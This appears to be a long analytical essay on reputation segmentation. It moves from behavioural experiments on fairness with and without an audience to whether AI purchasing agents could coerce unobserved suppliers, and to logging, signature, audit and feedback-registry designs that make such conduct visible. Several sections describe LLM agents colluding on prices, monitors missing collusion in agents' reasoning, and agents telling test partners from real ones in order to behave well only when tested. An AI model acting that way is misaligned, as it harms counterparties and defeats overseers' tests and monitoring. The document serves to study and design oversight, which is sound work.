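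The small average correlation for field studies can also hide large effects. In 2013 Erez Yoeli and colleagues reported an experiment with 2,413 Californians, whose electricity company wanted volunteers to let it turn down their air conditioning when high demand threatened to cause blackouts. The company posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, such as near the mailboxes. Residents wrote their name and flat number on some sheets, so that neighbours could see who had volunteered, and only a code on others. About three times as many people signed up when they had to give their names. This increase was more than four times as large as the effect of offering $25. If the share of volunteers had tripled from 3% to 9%, for example, the correlation would still be only about 0.13.

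The effect was larger in blocks of flats than in separate houses, and larger among owners than renters. Residents responded most to being visible when they were likely to keep meeting the people who could see the sheet, which suggests they cared about how those people would treat them later, as well as about momentary embarrassment.

People may also care more about some audiences than others. In 2007 James Habyarimana and colleagues described dictator games with about 300 residents of Kampala, Uganda. When recipients couldn't tell who had given the money, players treated members of their own ethnic group no better than anyone else. When recipients could see the giver, players who had been selfish in the anonymous game gave more to members of their own group. Habyarimana and colleagues concluded that these players expected punishment for selfishness from their own group but not from outsiders.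 This is a form of reputation segmentation, although both kinds of recipient saw what the giver did and the difference was in how players expected them to respond.

### When choice looks like chance

A recipient may know exactly what she received without knowing who is to blame. For example, when the bakery's money arrives late, the bakery doesn't know who caused the delay. This uncertainty makes partners reluctant to punish, and it also tempts the chain to pay late on purpose, since it has an excuse.

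*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested how people use such excuses. Dictators could keep $6 and give the recipient $1, or keep $5 and give $5. They played once and never learned who the recipient was. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, a computer chose at random if the dictator took too long, and the recipient could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had decided. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that the computer cut off 7 of the 29 dictators, and only 10 of the other 22 chose the equal split. The share of fair choices dropped from 74% to 45%, or to 34% if all seven slow dictators deliberately let the computer decide.

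People also avoid learning whether their choices hurt others. In a third version, dictators did not know whether the selfish option would hurt the recipient, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44% didn't click, and that 86% of those took the option better for themselves. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this pattern when even the experimenters could not link choices to individuals. Sharing responsibility has a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which the recipient lost out only if two deciders both chose selfishly, and each was much more likely to do so.

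Some people even pay for secrecy. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave dictators $10 to divide with a recipient but also let them leave with $9, in which case the recipient got nothing and never learned of the game. About a third were willing to leave. They could have kept all $10 by staying and giving nothing, so they gave up a dollar to avoid disappointing a recipient who knew about the game.

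Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, varied how plausibly people could blame chance for an unequal split. In pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin, one student, the dictator, chose how to divide $20 with the other. At the end, everyone in the room saw how much each student had received. With a known probability, a random split replaced the dictator's choice. In one condition, the random split gave the recipient either $1 or $19, with equal odds. Only the dictator could tell whether the split was random.

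| Dictator's choice | Chance never decides | Chance decides 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gives $10 | 69% | 34% |
| Gives $1 | 3% | 48% |
| Gives nothing | 17% | 10% |

These figures cover only the decisions that dictators made themselves. Most of those who stopped sharing equally gave exactly $1, the amount that chance might have given. Keeping everything would have earned them a dollar more but revealed their choice. When chance instead gave the recipient either nothing or everything, those hiding their choice gave nothing, and nobody gave $1. Chance was a good excuse because, even when it decided 75% of the time, a $1 gift had about a 76% probability of coming from chance.

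A weaker excuse was enough to produce much of the change, which appeared once chance had a 25% probability of deciding the outcome. Raising that probability from 50% to 75% made no statistically significant difference. If a supplier's customers pay late for innocent reasons one time in four, the supplier may therefore also face many deliberate delays.

People seem less willing to use an excuse against someone who has just helped or hurt them. Van der Weele and colleagues had 256 participants play two other games, and gave half of them the same kind of computer timer. In one game, a player could trust a partner with money, which the experimenters tripled, and the partner could return a share or keep it all. In the other, a player could take money from a partner, who could pay to punish the theft. The timer did not detectably change how often partners repaid trust or punished theft, and it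 cut them off in only 2 of 256 decisions. A producer who delivers good jam before being paid may therefore have some protection that a stranger hoping for generosity lacks, even when the buyer has a ready excuse.

### The same people with and without a score

Dictators have no later partners to impress, so these results mostly measure how much people dislike looking unfair. Measuring reputation segmentation requires observing the same people with and without an audience that can reward them. *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) reports such an experiment with 80 students in Zurich.

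Students met at random for 80 rounds. In each pair, one student could pay 6 points to give the other 15. For half of the experiment, a student had a score that showed later partners how often he had helped in his last five opportunities. For the other half, nobody he met could see his record. The students knew in advance that they would switch between the two conditions.

Students with a visible score helped partners who also had one 74% of the time, and students without one helped such partners 37% of the time. When the partner's score was hidden, the figures were 69% and 32%. Students without a visible score therefore still helped about half as often as students with one. Expressed as a correlation, the measure Bradley and colleagues used, the effect of a visible score was about 0.37, more than twice their average.

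The average combines students who behaved very differently. A quarter helped several times when they had a visible score and never when they did not. Including them, just over half at least doubled their helping rate when they had a visible score. Only a fifth helped no more often with a visible score than without one. A partner who expects everyone to help half as often in private will therefore be wrong about most people.

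Students with visible scores also seemed to know that the most profitable score was four out of five, because a fifth act of help cost more than it brought in. They tended to help more often when their score was below four and less often when it was above. When scores were hidden, the most common score was zero.

Segmentation paid well. Students who at least doubled their help when they were visible, and who gave little weight to whether their partner deserved it, earned 1.23 times the average. Those who rewarded helpful partners and changed their own behaviour little or not at all earned 0.69 times the average.

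Partners barely penalised the Zurich students whose scores were hidden. These students were about half as helpful as the others, but their partners helped them only about 5 percentage points less often. In the earlier models, a partner who knows that the central player is unobserved expects bad treatment and stays away. The Zurich students did not reason like that, or did not think it fair to blame people for a hidden score they hadn't chosen. They might have been harsher on someone who had deliberately hidden their score.

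The amount of decency that survives is fairly similar in the other experiments, though they hide different things:

| Experiment | What the hidden version conceals | Helpful or fair when visible | When hidden | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelmann and Fischbacher, partner's score visible | The helper's record | 74% | 37% | 50% |
| Engelmann and Fischbacher, partner's score hidden | The helper's record | 69% | 32% | 46% |
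| Dana, Weber and Kuang, timer | Whether a person or a computer chose | 74% | 34–45% | 47–61% |
| Andreoni and Bernheim, $1 condition | Whether a person or chance decided | 69% | 34% | 49% |

In Yoeli's experiment, people volunteered only about a third as often when they were unobserved. These shares may still be too high for a party that is truly unobserved. The Zurich students knew that the experimenters could see everything, and Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in 1996 that people in dictator games give less when experimenters can't tell who gave what.

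### From giving to coercing

The students had little to gain by misbehaving. In Zurich, helping someone cost 0.60 Swiss francs. Spiekermann describes a 2012 experiment with larger sums, in which Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner asked 701 members of the German public how they would divide €1,000 or €3,000. Some recipients would learn which sum was being divided, and others would not. Among people dividing €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the recipient could mistake it for half of €1,000, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would know the sum. But only one pair received real money, so the €3,000 was worth less than €10 per pair on average.

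The experiments were also short. The Zurich sessions lasted little more than an hour, and the students who had been helping for strategic reasons began to stop near the end. A firm that expects to trade for decades has more reason to protect its reputation in dealings that others can see, but it also has more time to learn which dealings nobody sees.

The largest gap is that these experiments mostly measure generosity. A dictator who keeps the money withholds a windfall from a stranger, whereas the chain takes money it has already promised to a producer who cannot leave. People might be more reluctant to do that, even in private. But John List and Nicholas Bardsley found that when dictators could also take money from the other player, many did, and giving fell sharply. Their studies varied the dictators' options but not whether anyone was watching. In van der Weele's game with theft, the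 victim always knew who had taken the money, and the timer gave an excuse only to the person deciding whether to punish.

The Zurich experiment also tested only the extremes of the leak probability q, since a student's score was visible either to every later partner or to none. It therefore cannot show whether people would behave better at a q of 0.1 than at 0.02, a difference that was decisive for the jam producer.

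## Whether AI agents could keep separate reputations

Suppose the supermarket chain hands its purchasing to an AI agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. The chain's agent negotiates privately with the jam producer and, separately, with the bakery, and both suppliers may use agents too. Whether the chain can still bargain hard with one supplier and conciliate the other depends partly on what the suppliers attach a reputation to.

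### What carries the reputation

The producer might blame the account that sent the demand, the agent that used the account, the model inside the agent or the chain itself. The agent is a model with particular instructions, tools and memory. Many firms can run copies of the same model at once, each with different instructions.

| What carries the reputation | Who can learn from the squeeze | How the chain can escape it |
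|---|---|---|
| The account | Anyone who looks up that account | Open another account |
| The deployed agent | Anyone who knows which accounts it uses | Rename it or change its instructions |
| The model | Anyone who deals with any copy | Switch to another model |
| The chain | Anyone who deals with the chain, through people or software | Trade through a company nobody associates with it |

A reputation that attaches to the model spreads furthest, but much of the loss may fall on firms that had no part in the squeeze. Suppose 1,000 firms, including the chain, use the same model, and each loses trust worth 1 when news of the squeeze gets out. The total loss is 1,000, but the chain weighs only its own loss of 1 against a gain of 20. The model's developer has reason to care about the total, but it did not write the chain's instructions and may never hear of the squeeze.

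A bakery that hears about the squeeze also can't tell whether the model tends to behave this way or the chain told it to. One model's behaviour can vary a great deal. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for competing firms. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit, the copies averaged 0.44 when told simply to maximise profit and 0.61 when their instructions encouraged collusion. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it generated text could move the average anywhere from 0.01 to 0.78.

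Where the agents meet also affects who can connect one dealing with another. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. A marketplace operator could notice that the chain's agent treats dependent suppliers badly, but on the open internet perhaps nobody sees more than one side of one dealing.

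### Private exchanges and opaque partners

Two agents can negotiate without publishing anything, so the leak probability q starts low. A human buyer might mention the squeeze to a friend at a bakery or talk about it at a new job, but an AI agent can share information only as its connections allow.

The technical standards for dealings between agents are designed for agents that cannot see each other's internal workings. The A2A Protocol's specification and its release candidate, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)*, both aim to let agents from different makers work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent that hands over a task sees a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's model or plan.

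The producer's agent therefore can't find out whether the chain's agent has instructions to squeeze suppliers with no other customers. But it has every message it received, and the producer can pass those messages on even if the chain's internal plan stays hidden. The release candidate also lists tracing and monitoring among its aims.

Inspecting the agent might also reveal less than one would expect. In the pricing experiment, researchers had seven language models judge how collusive the agents' written reasoning was. None of the models' judgements tracked the change in behaviour as the researchers moved the agents from nearly competitive to highly collusive pricing.

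Software can also adjust its conduct to each partner more finely than a purchasing department could. In the earlier illustration with 21 partners, squeezing one of them gained 20 and cost 9 × (1 + 20q). If the chain knows only that q averages 0.1 among its small suppliers, a squeeze costs 27 on average, so the chain leaves them alone. Now suppose an agent can tell from public information that q is 0.02 for half of them and 0.18 for the rest. The average q is still 0.1, but squeezing a supplier from the first half costs only 12.6, which makes it profitable.

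This advantage depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. If the agent estimates q at 0.02 for a supplier whose q is really 0.08, the squeeze costs 23.4 and loses money. A firm that writes such a rule into its agent's instructions also creates evidence that a court could obtain or a former employee could reveal. But harmful conduct does not always need a written rule. The pricing agents earned more than the competitive profit even though their basic instructions did not mention collusion.

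### Replacing a damaged identity

If the producer's complaint attaches only to an account, the chain can open another one. An A2A agent publishes a card with its name, skills and technical details, but according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card need not name the agent's provider or carry a cryptographic signature. A new name may therefore be very easy to get. In the theory of cheap pseudonyms, honest newcomers then have to accept worse treatment at first.

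Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital that an AI agent can preserve or cash in. The agent has an average rating, F, and a depth of track record, M, each between 0 and 1. Together they determine v, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent. In the paper's numerical example, v is the square root of F × M.

An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business. In any period, it can instead steal a share θ of everything customers have entrusted to it, pay a reset cost to re-enter the market, and start again with almost no reputation. Gatta and colleagues call this a one-shot deviation. The market may also demand a stake, which is a deposit equal to a share s of the business the agent handles. The agent loses the stake if it steals, and even an honest agent bears a cost of a per period for each unit it has tied up in the stake.

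A better reputation gives the agent more future fees to lose, but also more to steal. When reputations change very slowly, the second effect is stronger if

θ − s > (f − as)/(1−δ).

The left side is the gain from theft per unit of business, minus the lost stake. The right side is the value of all present and future fees on that unit, minus the cost of the stake. If the inequality holds, the temptation to steal grows with the agent's reputation. If it is reversed, a better reputation makes the agent more reliable.

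With θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, δ = 0.9 and no stake, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.6, so the temptation to steal grows with reputation. The reset cost is 0.05, and a new identity starts with v = 0.01. The table compares honesty and theft in the limiting case where reputations change only if the agent steals. The last row adds a stake of 10%, with a = 0.03.

| Business entrusted to the agent (v) | Stake | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
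|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| 1 | None | 0.600 | 0.655 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a stake, theft becomes profitable once v exceeds about 0.45. An agent with a perfect rating reaches that point when its record is at about a fifth of its maximum depth. The extra trust customers place in it because of its rating then gives it a reason to steal from them. A stake of about 8% prevents this at any level of reputation. Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for reputations that change slowly, and found that a large enough stake eliminated every case in which theft was profitable. The simple pattern starts to fail when reputations change faster.

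Stakes make honest business less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into their service. If the market lets a known thief keep its account with a lower rating, the thief also keeps much of its track record, so theft is usually more attractive than if the thief had to start afresh.

The agent in this model steals from all of its customers at once, and the market finds out. An agent that kept separate reputations would steal only from a customer whose complaint was unlikely to spread. Suppose an agent with v = 1 and a 10% stake has a one-off customer who accounts for a twentieth of its business this period. Stealing from that customer alone brings in 0.035 and forfeits a fee of 0.003. If the theft comes to light, the agent loses its stake of 0.1 and future fees worth about 0.51. The theft is therefore profitable if q, the probability that it comes to light, is below about 0.05. A stake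 large enough to deter open theft from all customers does not protect a customer like this one.

### Transcripts, copies and test partners

Dealings between agents leave a written record that a victim can easily copy. The jam producer could send the chain's demands to every bakery in the region within seconds. But the producer kept quiet mainly because it feared retaliation, further demands from other buyers and trouble with its bank, and easier messaging reduces none of these risks. Text is also easy to forge, so a bakery needs some reason to believe that a transcript is real.

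The recipients must also draw similar conclusions from what they read. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) simulates populations that follow different rules for judging others. Everybody shares the same opinion of each player when there is gossip, but otherwise relies on their own. Most of the possible rules lead to almost no cooperation without gossip. The rule taken from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, does moderately well with and without gossip.

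Gossip could be hard to sustain among agents that pursue only their own interest. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies this in a game where one agent can accept a loss to give another a larger gain. Self-interested agents have no reason to give unless others are more likely to help those who give. Some earlier work on reputation among language-model agents included altruistic agents from the start or assumed a central system that made everyone's conduct visible.

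Using many copies could make it harder to keep reputations separate, even if few victims talk. Suppose copies of one model squeeze 1,000 suppliers, and each victim has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing what happened. The chance of at least one exposure is over 99%. If people attribute the conduct to the model, a complaint from a stranger in another industry also warns the bakery. The risk of exposure deters squeezing only if whoever controls the copies also bears the loss. Even then, once exposure is almost certain, squeezing another supplier adds little to the expected loss, as in the earlier example with 21 partners.

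Testing one copy of a model also reveals more about the others if they behave alike. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people in the prisoner's dilemma. Human cooperation rates in earlier studies ranged from 20% to 50%. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or did not cooperate at all. Suppose a partner knows that a model cooperates either 95% or 5% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. One defection makes the partner 95% sure that the model is the uncooperative kind, and a second makes it 99.7% sure. The same two tests on one human buyer would reveal much less about the chain's other buyers.

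But a model that always cooperates in one game may not do so in another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) argues against describing a model by a single cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs, because the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt both affect what a model does. A few tests in English with small payoffs may reveal little about how copies of the same model would treat a dependent supplier in a large contract written in Polish. The chain's instructions could also change how the copies behave.

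Tests could also deter misconduct directly if the agent can't tell them from real dealings. Suppose one partner in ten is a tester who would publish any coercion. Even if real victims never complain, q is then 0.1, above the threshold of 0.061 at which coercing one of 21 partners stops being profitable. But the agent may be able to spot some tests. Suppose the order is unusually tidy in 80% of tests and 5% of real dealings. When the order isn't tidy, the probability that the partner is a tester is only about 2.3%, so coercion is profitable again. An agent that behaved well only when it saw a tidy order would pass 80% of tests and still coerce 95% of its real partners.

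Test partners therefore need to resemble real ones in size, wording and history, and to keep changing. *Collusion Risks* argues for similar precautions when certifying pricing agents. Test problems should stay off the public internet, and the certifier should replace them often so that nobody can tune a model to pass.

### Agents told that they are watched

The pricing experiment also tested whether a warning changes what agents do. The researchers ran each version 20 times, with 300 rounds per run. The competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93.

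| Warning added to the instruction to maximise profit | Average price | Profit on the scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Someone will monitor your behaviour | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Someone will monitor your thoughts | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Someone will monitor both | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap, so the apparent effect of monitoring behaviour could be chance. The warning also came with no penalty. In another version, a copy of the same model acted as a warden and imposed fines, but profits still averaged 0.39. These results come from a small model. Instructions against collusion mostly made it price irrationally, but the paper reports that they worked better with the larger GPT-5.4.

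Larger models do seem to change their wording when a prompt mentions observers. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among agents based on GPT-5.2 about whether AI has consciousness. In every version, the agents' vocabulary became more varied during the debate. Variety rose by 24–25% when the prompt said that observers were recording and evaluating the agents, by 22% when the observer was an automated auditor, and by 18% when researchers watched without evaluating them. The agents had nothing to gain or lose in these debates, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would offer a watched supplier a better price.

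Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by exploiting the others. In one game, cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2. All six models defected when they played only once. Repetition could make cooperation worthwhile, but the models cooperated far less when partners changed. Contracts that attached payments to players' actions worked best, along with mediators that chose for players who delegated to them.

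The models mostly justified their decisions by self-interest and strategic reasoning. An agent that reasons this way might treat a supplier well if it expects to deal with that supplier again, and badly if only other suppliers could respond. But the rules of these games specified who would play again and what each player could see, whereas the chain's agent would have to work this out.

There is even less evidence from real markets. Gatta and colleagues leave it to future research to test their model on data from markets where autonomous agents trade. No study appears to have compared how AI agents coerce partners when others are watching and when nobody is.

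Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, told agents in a single-round prisoner's dilemma either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous, and measured the difference in cooperation. A test of coercion could keep this comparison but replace the prisoner's dilemma with a negotiation in which the agent has power over its partner. The experimenters would need to vary separately whether the partner can leave and whether others will learn how the agent treats the partner. Otherwise, they could not tell whether an agent coerced the jam producer because no one else would find out or because the producer had no other customer.

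## Making dealings between AI agents observable

The jam producer's agent keeps a copy of every message in which the supermarket chain's agent demanded a lower price. A bakery that receives this copy can't be sure who sent the messages, whether the producer altered them, or whether the chain treats other suppliers the same way. Agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could help, and Alan Chan and colleagues examined all three in a 2024 paper on visibility into AI agents. In 2025 Chan and other co-authors broadened the idea to "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that attribute actions to an agent or its user, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Any such measure helps the jam producer to the extent that it raises the leak probability q in a dealing that nobody else would otherwise see.

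### An identity that leads to somebody

The chain can abandon an account that attracts complaints, so the agent's identity has to be traceable to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Others can then sue, fine or refuse to deal with that principal.

The usual tool is a digital signature. The chain keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed a text and that nobody has changed the text since. Somebody also has to vouch that the public key belongs to the chain.

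Current protocols do only part of this. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes a signature on the agent's card in the A2A protocol. A valid signature shows who published the card, but it doesn't cover what the agent later says in a negotiation. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, lets a user authorise an agent's key. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, it leaves attesting the agent's identity to systems such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which signs that identity into the agent's web requests. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure.

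The chain could still trade through a small company or buy an identity with a clean history. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for public registries of agents, each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. An identity check protects the producer better if it reveals who ultimately owns the business and if the agent's history shows any sale of its identity.

### Receipts on both sides

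Signatures can also make a transcript hard to forge. Suppose both agents sign every message and include a hash of the previous message, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Neither side can then alter a message or remove one from the middle, and either side can prove what the other wrote.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes receipts of this kind for purchases. The merchant signs a checkout listing the goods and the price. The user either approves it directly or signs limits in advance, such as buying a pair of shoes once they cost less than $100, and leaves the agent to sign the final purchase. A second authorisation goes to the payment firms and includes a hash of the checkout to tie the two together. The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt. In a dispute, the merchant can supply the evidence about the goods, the payment firms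 can supply the evidence about the money, and the buyer's agent can supply either.

These receipts would reveal the squeeze only if the parties had also signed the original order. AP2 leaves the bargaining before a checkout to other protocols, so if the producer gives in and signs a new checkout at four fifths of the agreed price, its receipts show a properly authorised sale at that price. AP2 may not settle an argument about the jam either. The Internet-Draft *draft-stone-vcap-ap2-binding-00* points out that AP2 does not define what counts as confirmation of delivery, and proposes a cryptographic proof of delivery. The draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

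The chain can get around signed messages by making its threat over the telephone or by refusing to deal with suppliers who insist on signatures. Even a producer with perfect receipts may not show them to anyone if it fears retaliation.

### Logs that nobody can trim

A party that keeps its own records can leave out unfavorable ones. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) observe in *AgentReputation* that signatures authenticate log entries but do not stop the operator from selectively deleting them. They propose, but have not yet tested, keeping the bulky evidence in ordinary storage and putting cryptographic fingerprints of it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

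An append-only log works like the signed messages. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so if the chain deletes entry 57, entry 58 no longer matches. The chain could still rewrite everything from entry 57 onwards, so it has to give outsiders the latest hash every day. A rewritten log would not match the hashes they hold.

Such a log stops bribes from erasing complaints, as they can in review systems. A client can revoke its feedback on ERC-8004's registries, but the revoked entry stays visible, so outsiders can still see a complaint that a supplier was paid to withdraw. The log doesn't show dealings that were never recorded in it. An outsider can find such an omission only by comparing the chain's log with someone else's records, such as the producer's receipts or the bank's list of payments.

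The main protocols differ in how much of this they provide:

| Protocol | Introduced | What it records | Who can read it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | April 2025 | The agent's card, and the messages and status of each task | The card is for prospective callers, the task for those involved | Anything that would inform other partners |
| x402 | May 2025 | A payment, usually on a blockchain | Anyone | What the payment was for |
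| ERC-8004 | August 2025 | Identities, and feedback on agents | Anyone | Proof that a dealing took place |
| AP2 | September 2025 | Signed purchases, authorisations and receipts | Each party reads its own share | Bargaining and delivery |

The A2A protocol keeps dealings private by default. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* states that a server must return only the tasks that the caller is allowed to see. x402 payments are public, but SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* notes that observers struggle to tell them from ordinary transfers. The company that processes a payment often knows best what it was for.

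Several bodies will develop the next versions. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, has taken over AP2 and is developing it in two working groups. AP2 does not yet specify how long the parties must keep receipts or how an outsider could retrieve them. ERC-8004, which was still a draft in May 2026, is the only one of the four designed to show strangers how an agent has behaved.

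### Feedback without a dealing behind it

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard that defines one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The first draft appeared on 13 August 2025. The identity and feedback registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

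Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files linked in these records and gathered data on fees and payments. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
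| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

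Most registrations seem to be placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never supplied the address of a registration file. The second row counts services declared in a file, so even agents with declared services may not have been running. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, so the account that registers an agent often isn't the one that runs it. Registrations have kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at over 550,000 by October 2026.

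Xiong and colleagues looked for evidence of real dealings in the file attached to each feedback record. They counted a file as proof of payment if it cited a transaction, and as linked to a task if it named a task or a tool. They treated records without a readable file as having no evidence. Reviewers might have paid for a service without recording it in the file, so the researchers also checked payments on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have paid in another way, but most of this feedback gives a reader no way to tell whether the reviewer was a customer.

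The contract that runs the feedback registry forbids an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but an owner can evade this rule by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced where each reviewer's account got its first money, and flagged reviewers whose funds traced back to the same source. A shared source does not prove coordination, since a platform might pay the first fees of many unrelated users. But in the largest groups, reviewers also rated long lists of agents using the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

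The scores are also easy to move, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. To raise an average m over n ratings to a target τ, an attacker then needs

k = n × (τ − m)/(100 − τ)

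perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90, which costs about one cent on Base. The median agent needs only one.

Earlier versions of the standard had a stronger defence. Nobody could rate an agent without its signed permission, which it was expected to give the client when it accepted a task. This would have blocked many strangers, but an owner could still have given permission to its own extra accounts, and an agent could have withheld permission from a client it meant to mistreat. The first draft also protected only buyers, because clients rated the agents that worked for them. The jam producer does the work, so it could not have rated the chain's agent. In the version now in use it can, provided the chain has registered the agent.

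Xiong and colleagues recommend that every feedback record cite a settled payment or a confirmed task. They would also replace the average with a median, limit each reviewer's influence, and treat accounts with a common funder as one reviewer. An owner could still pay itself through other accounts, but it would have to spread the payments over accounts with unrelated funding. If the chain never pays for the jam, however, the producer has no payment to cite, so a signed order should count as evidence too.

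AgentValve instead limits what a false reputation can earn. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment to a stranger goes through only if a path of these trust links has enough unused capacity to cover it. Suppose honest agents have extended two links, each worth 10, to a cheat and its associates. The cheat can put at most 20 of the honest agents' money at risk at any moment, whether it has four false identities or 10,000, because they all depend on the same two links. This protects buyers who pay in advance, but it does little for a supplier under pressure from a large buyer, since the supplier is waiting for money rather than sending it.

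### How many dealings to audit

An auditor can examine dealings that nobody has complained about, whereas feedback depends on victims being willing to speak. The auditor should choose dealings at random after they have closed and the parties have submitted hashes of their logs. The chain's agent then cannot recognise an audit while bargaining, as it might recognise a test partner, and cannot secretly alter the records afterwards.

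Let r be the share of victims who report, and c the chance that a report reaches the chain's other partners and convinces them. Let a be the share of dealings that auditors examine, and d the chance that they recognise coercion and publish it. If reports and audits are independent, coercion stays hidden only when both fail, so

q = 1 − (1 − rc)(1 − ad).

In the earlier illustration with 21 partners, a chain that coerces one supplier loses 9 for certain and another 180 if the news gets out, which happens with probability q. Coercion that gains the chain g is therefore not worthwhile once q reaches (g − 9)/180. The table assumes that auditors recognise coercion 80% of the time.

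| Situation | q needed | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 20, nobody reports | 0.061 | 7.6% |
| Gain of 20, 10% of victims report and 30% of reports succeed | 0.061 | 4.0% |
| Gain of 20, 10% report and 60% of reports succeed | 0.061 | 0.15% |
| Gain of 50, 10% report and 30% of reports succeed | 0.228 | 25% |
| Gain of 20 from each of up to five dependent suppliers, 10% report and 30% of reports succeed | 0.092 | 8.0% |

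Signed receipts could explain the difference between the second row and the third, because other partners are more likely to believe a complaint that comes with proof. In that case receipts replace nearly all the audits, even though no more victims come forward. Audits matter most where victims are silent or the gain is large. If the gain is above 189, no audit rate deters the chain, and deterrence would require a fine or a forfeited deposit. A deposit of 180 that the chain loses on discovery would halve the q needed in the first three rows to about 0.031.

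All these rates are invented, and there seem to be no measurements for dealings between agents. The formula also assumes that every dealing is equally likely to be audited. If the chain keeps half of its coercive dealings out of the log, auditors must examine twice as many of the logged dealings, and if it keeps all of them out, auditing the log catches none of them. The chain might also bribe the auditor. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random and having others cross-check their work, which makes it harder to know whom to bribe.

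### Proving a fact without showing the deal

The chain may have good reasons to keep its prices from competitors. The bakery doesn't need to know the prices, but it wants to know whether the chain pays on time. Selective disclosure lets the chain prove that it does without revealing the rest of the deal.

AP2 uses a format called SD-JWT. The issuer of a document pairs each item with a random number, hashes each pair, and signs the list of hashes. The holder can later reveal the payment date and its random number while keeping the price hidden. The reader hashes the revealed pair and checks that the result is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a reader could try every plausible price until a hash matched.

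A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes adding such proofs to ERC-8004. An agent could prove that its audit score is at least 80 without revealing the score, or that a real person is behind the agent without revealing who.

A true statement can still mislead. Suppose the chain proves that it paid 95% of 400 invoices within thirty days. If dependent suppliers sent 20 of those invoices, the chain could have paid all 20 late and every other invoice on time. The bakery should therefore choose the question itself and ask for the share paid on time within each group of suppliers. Even then, the proof covers only the invoices in the log.

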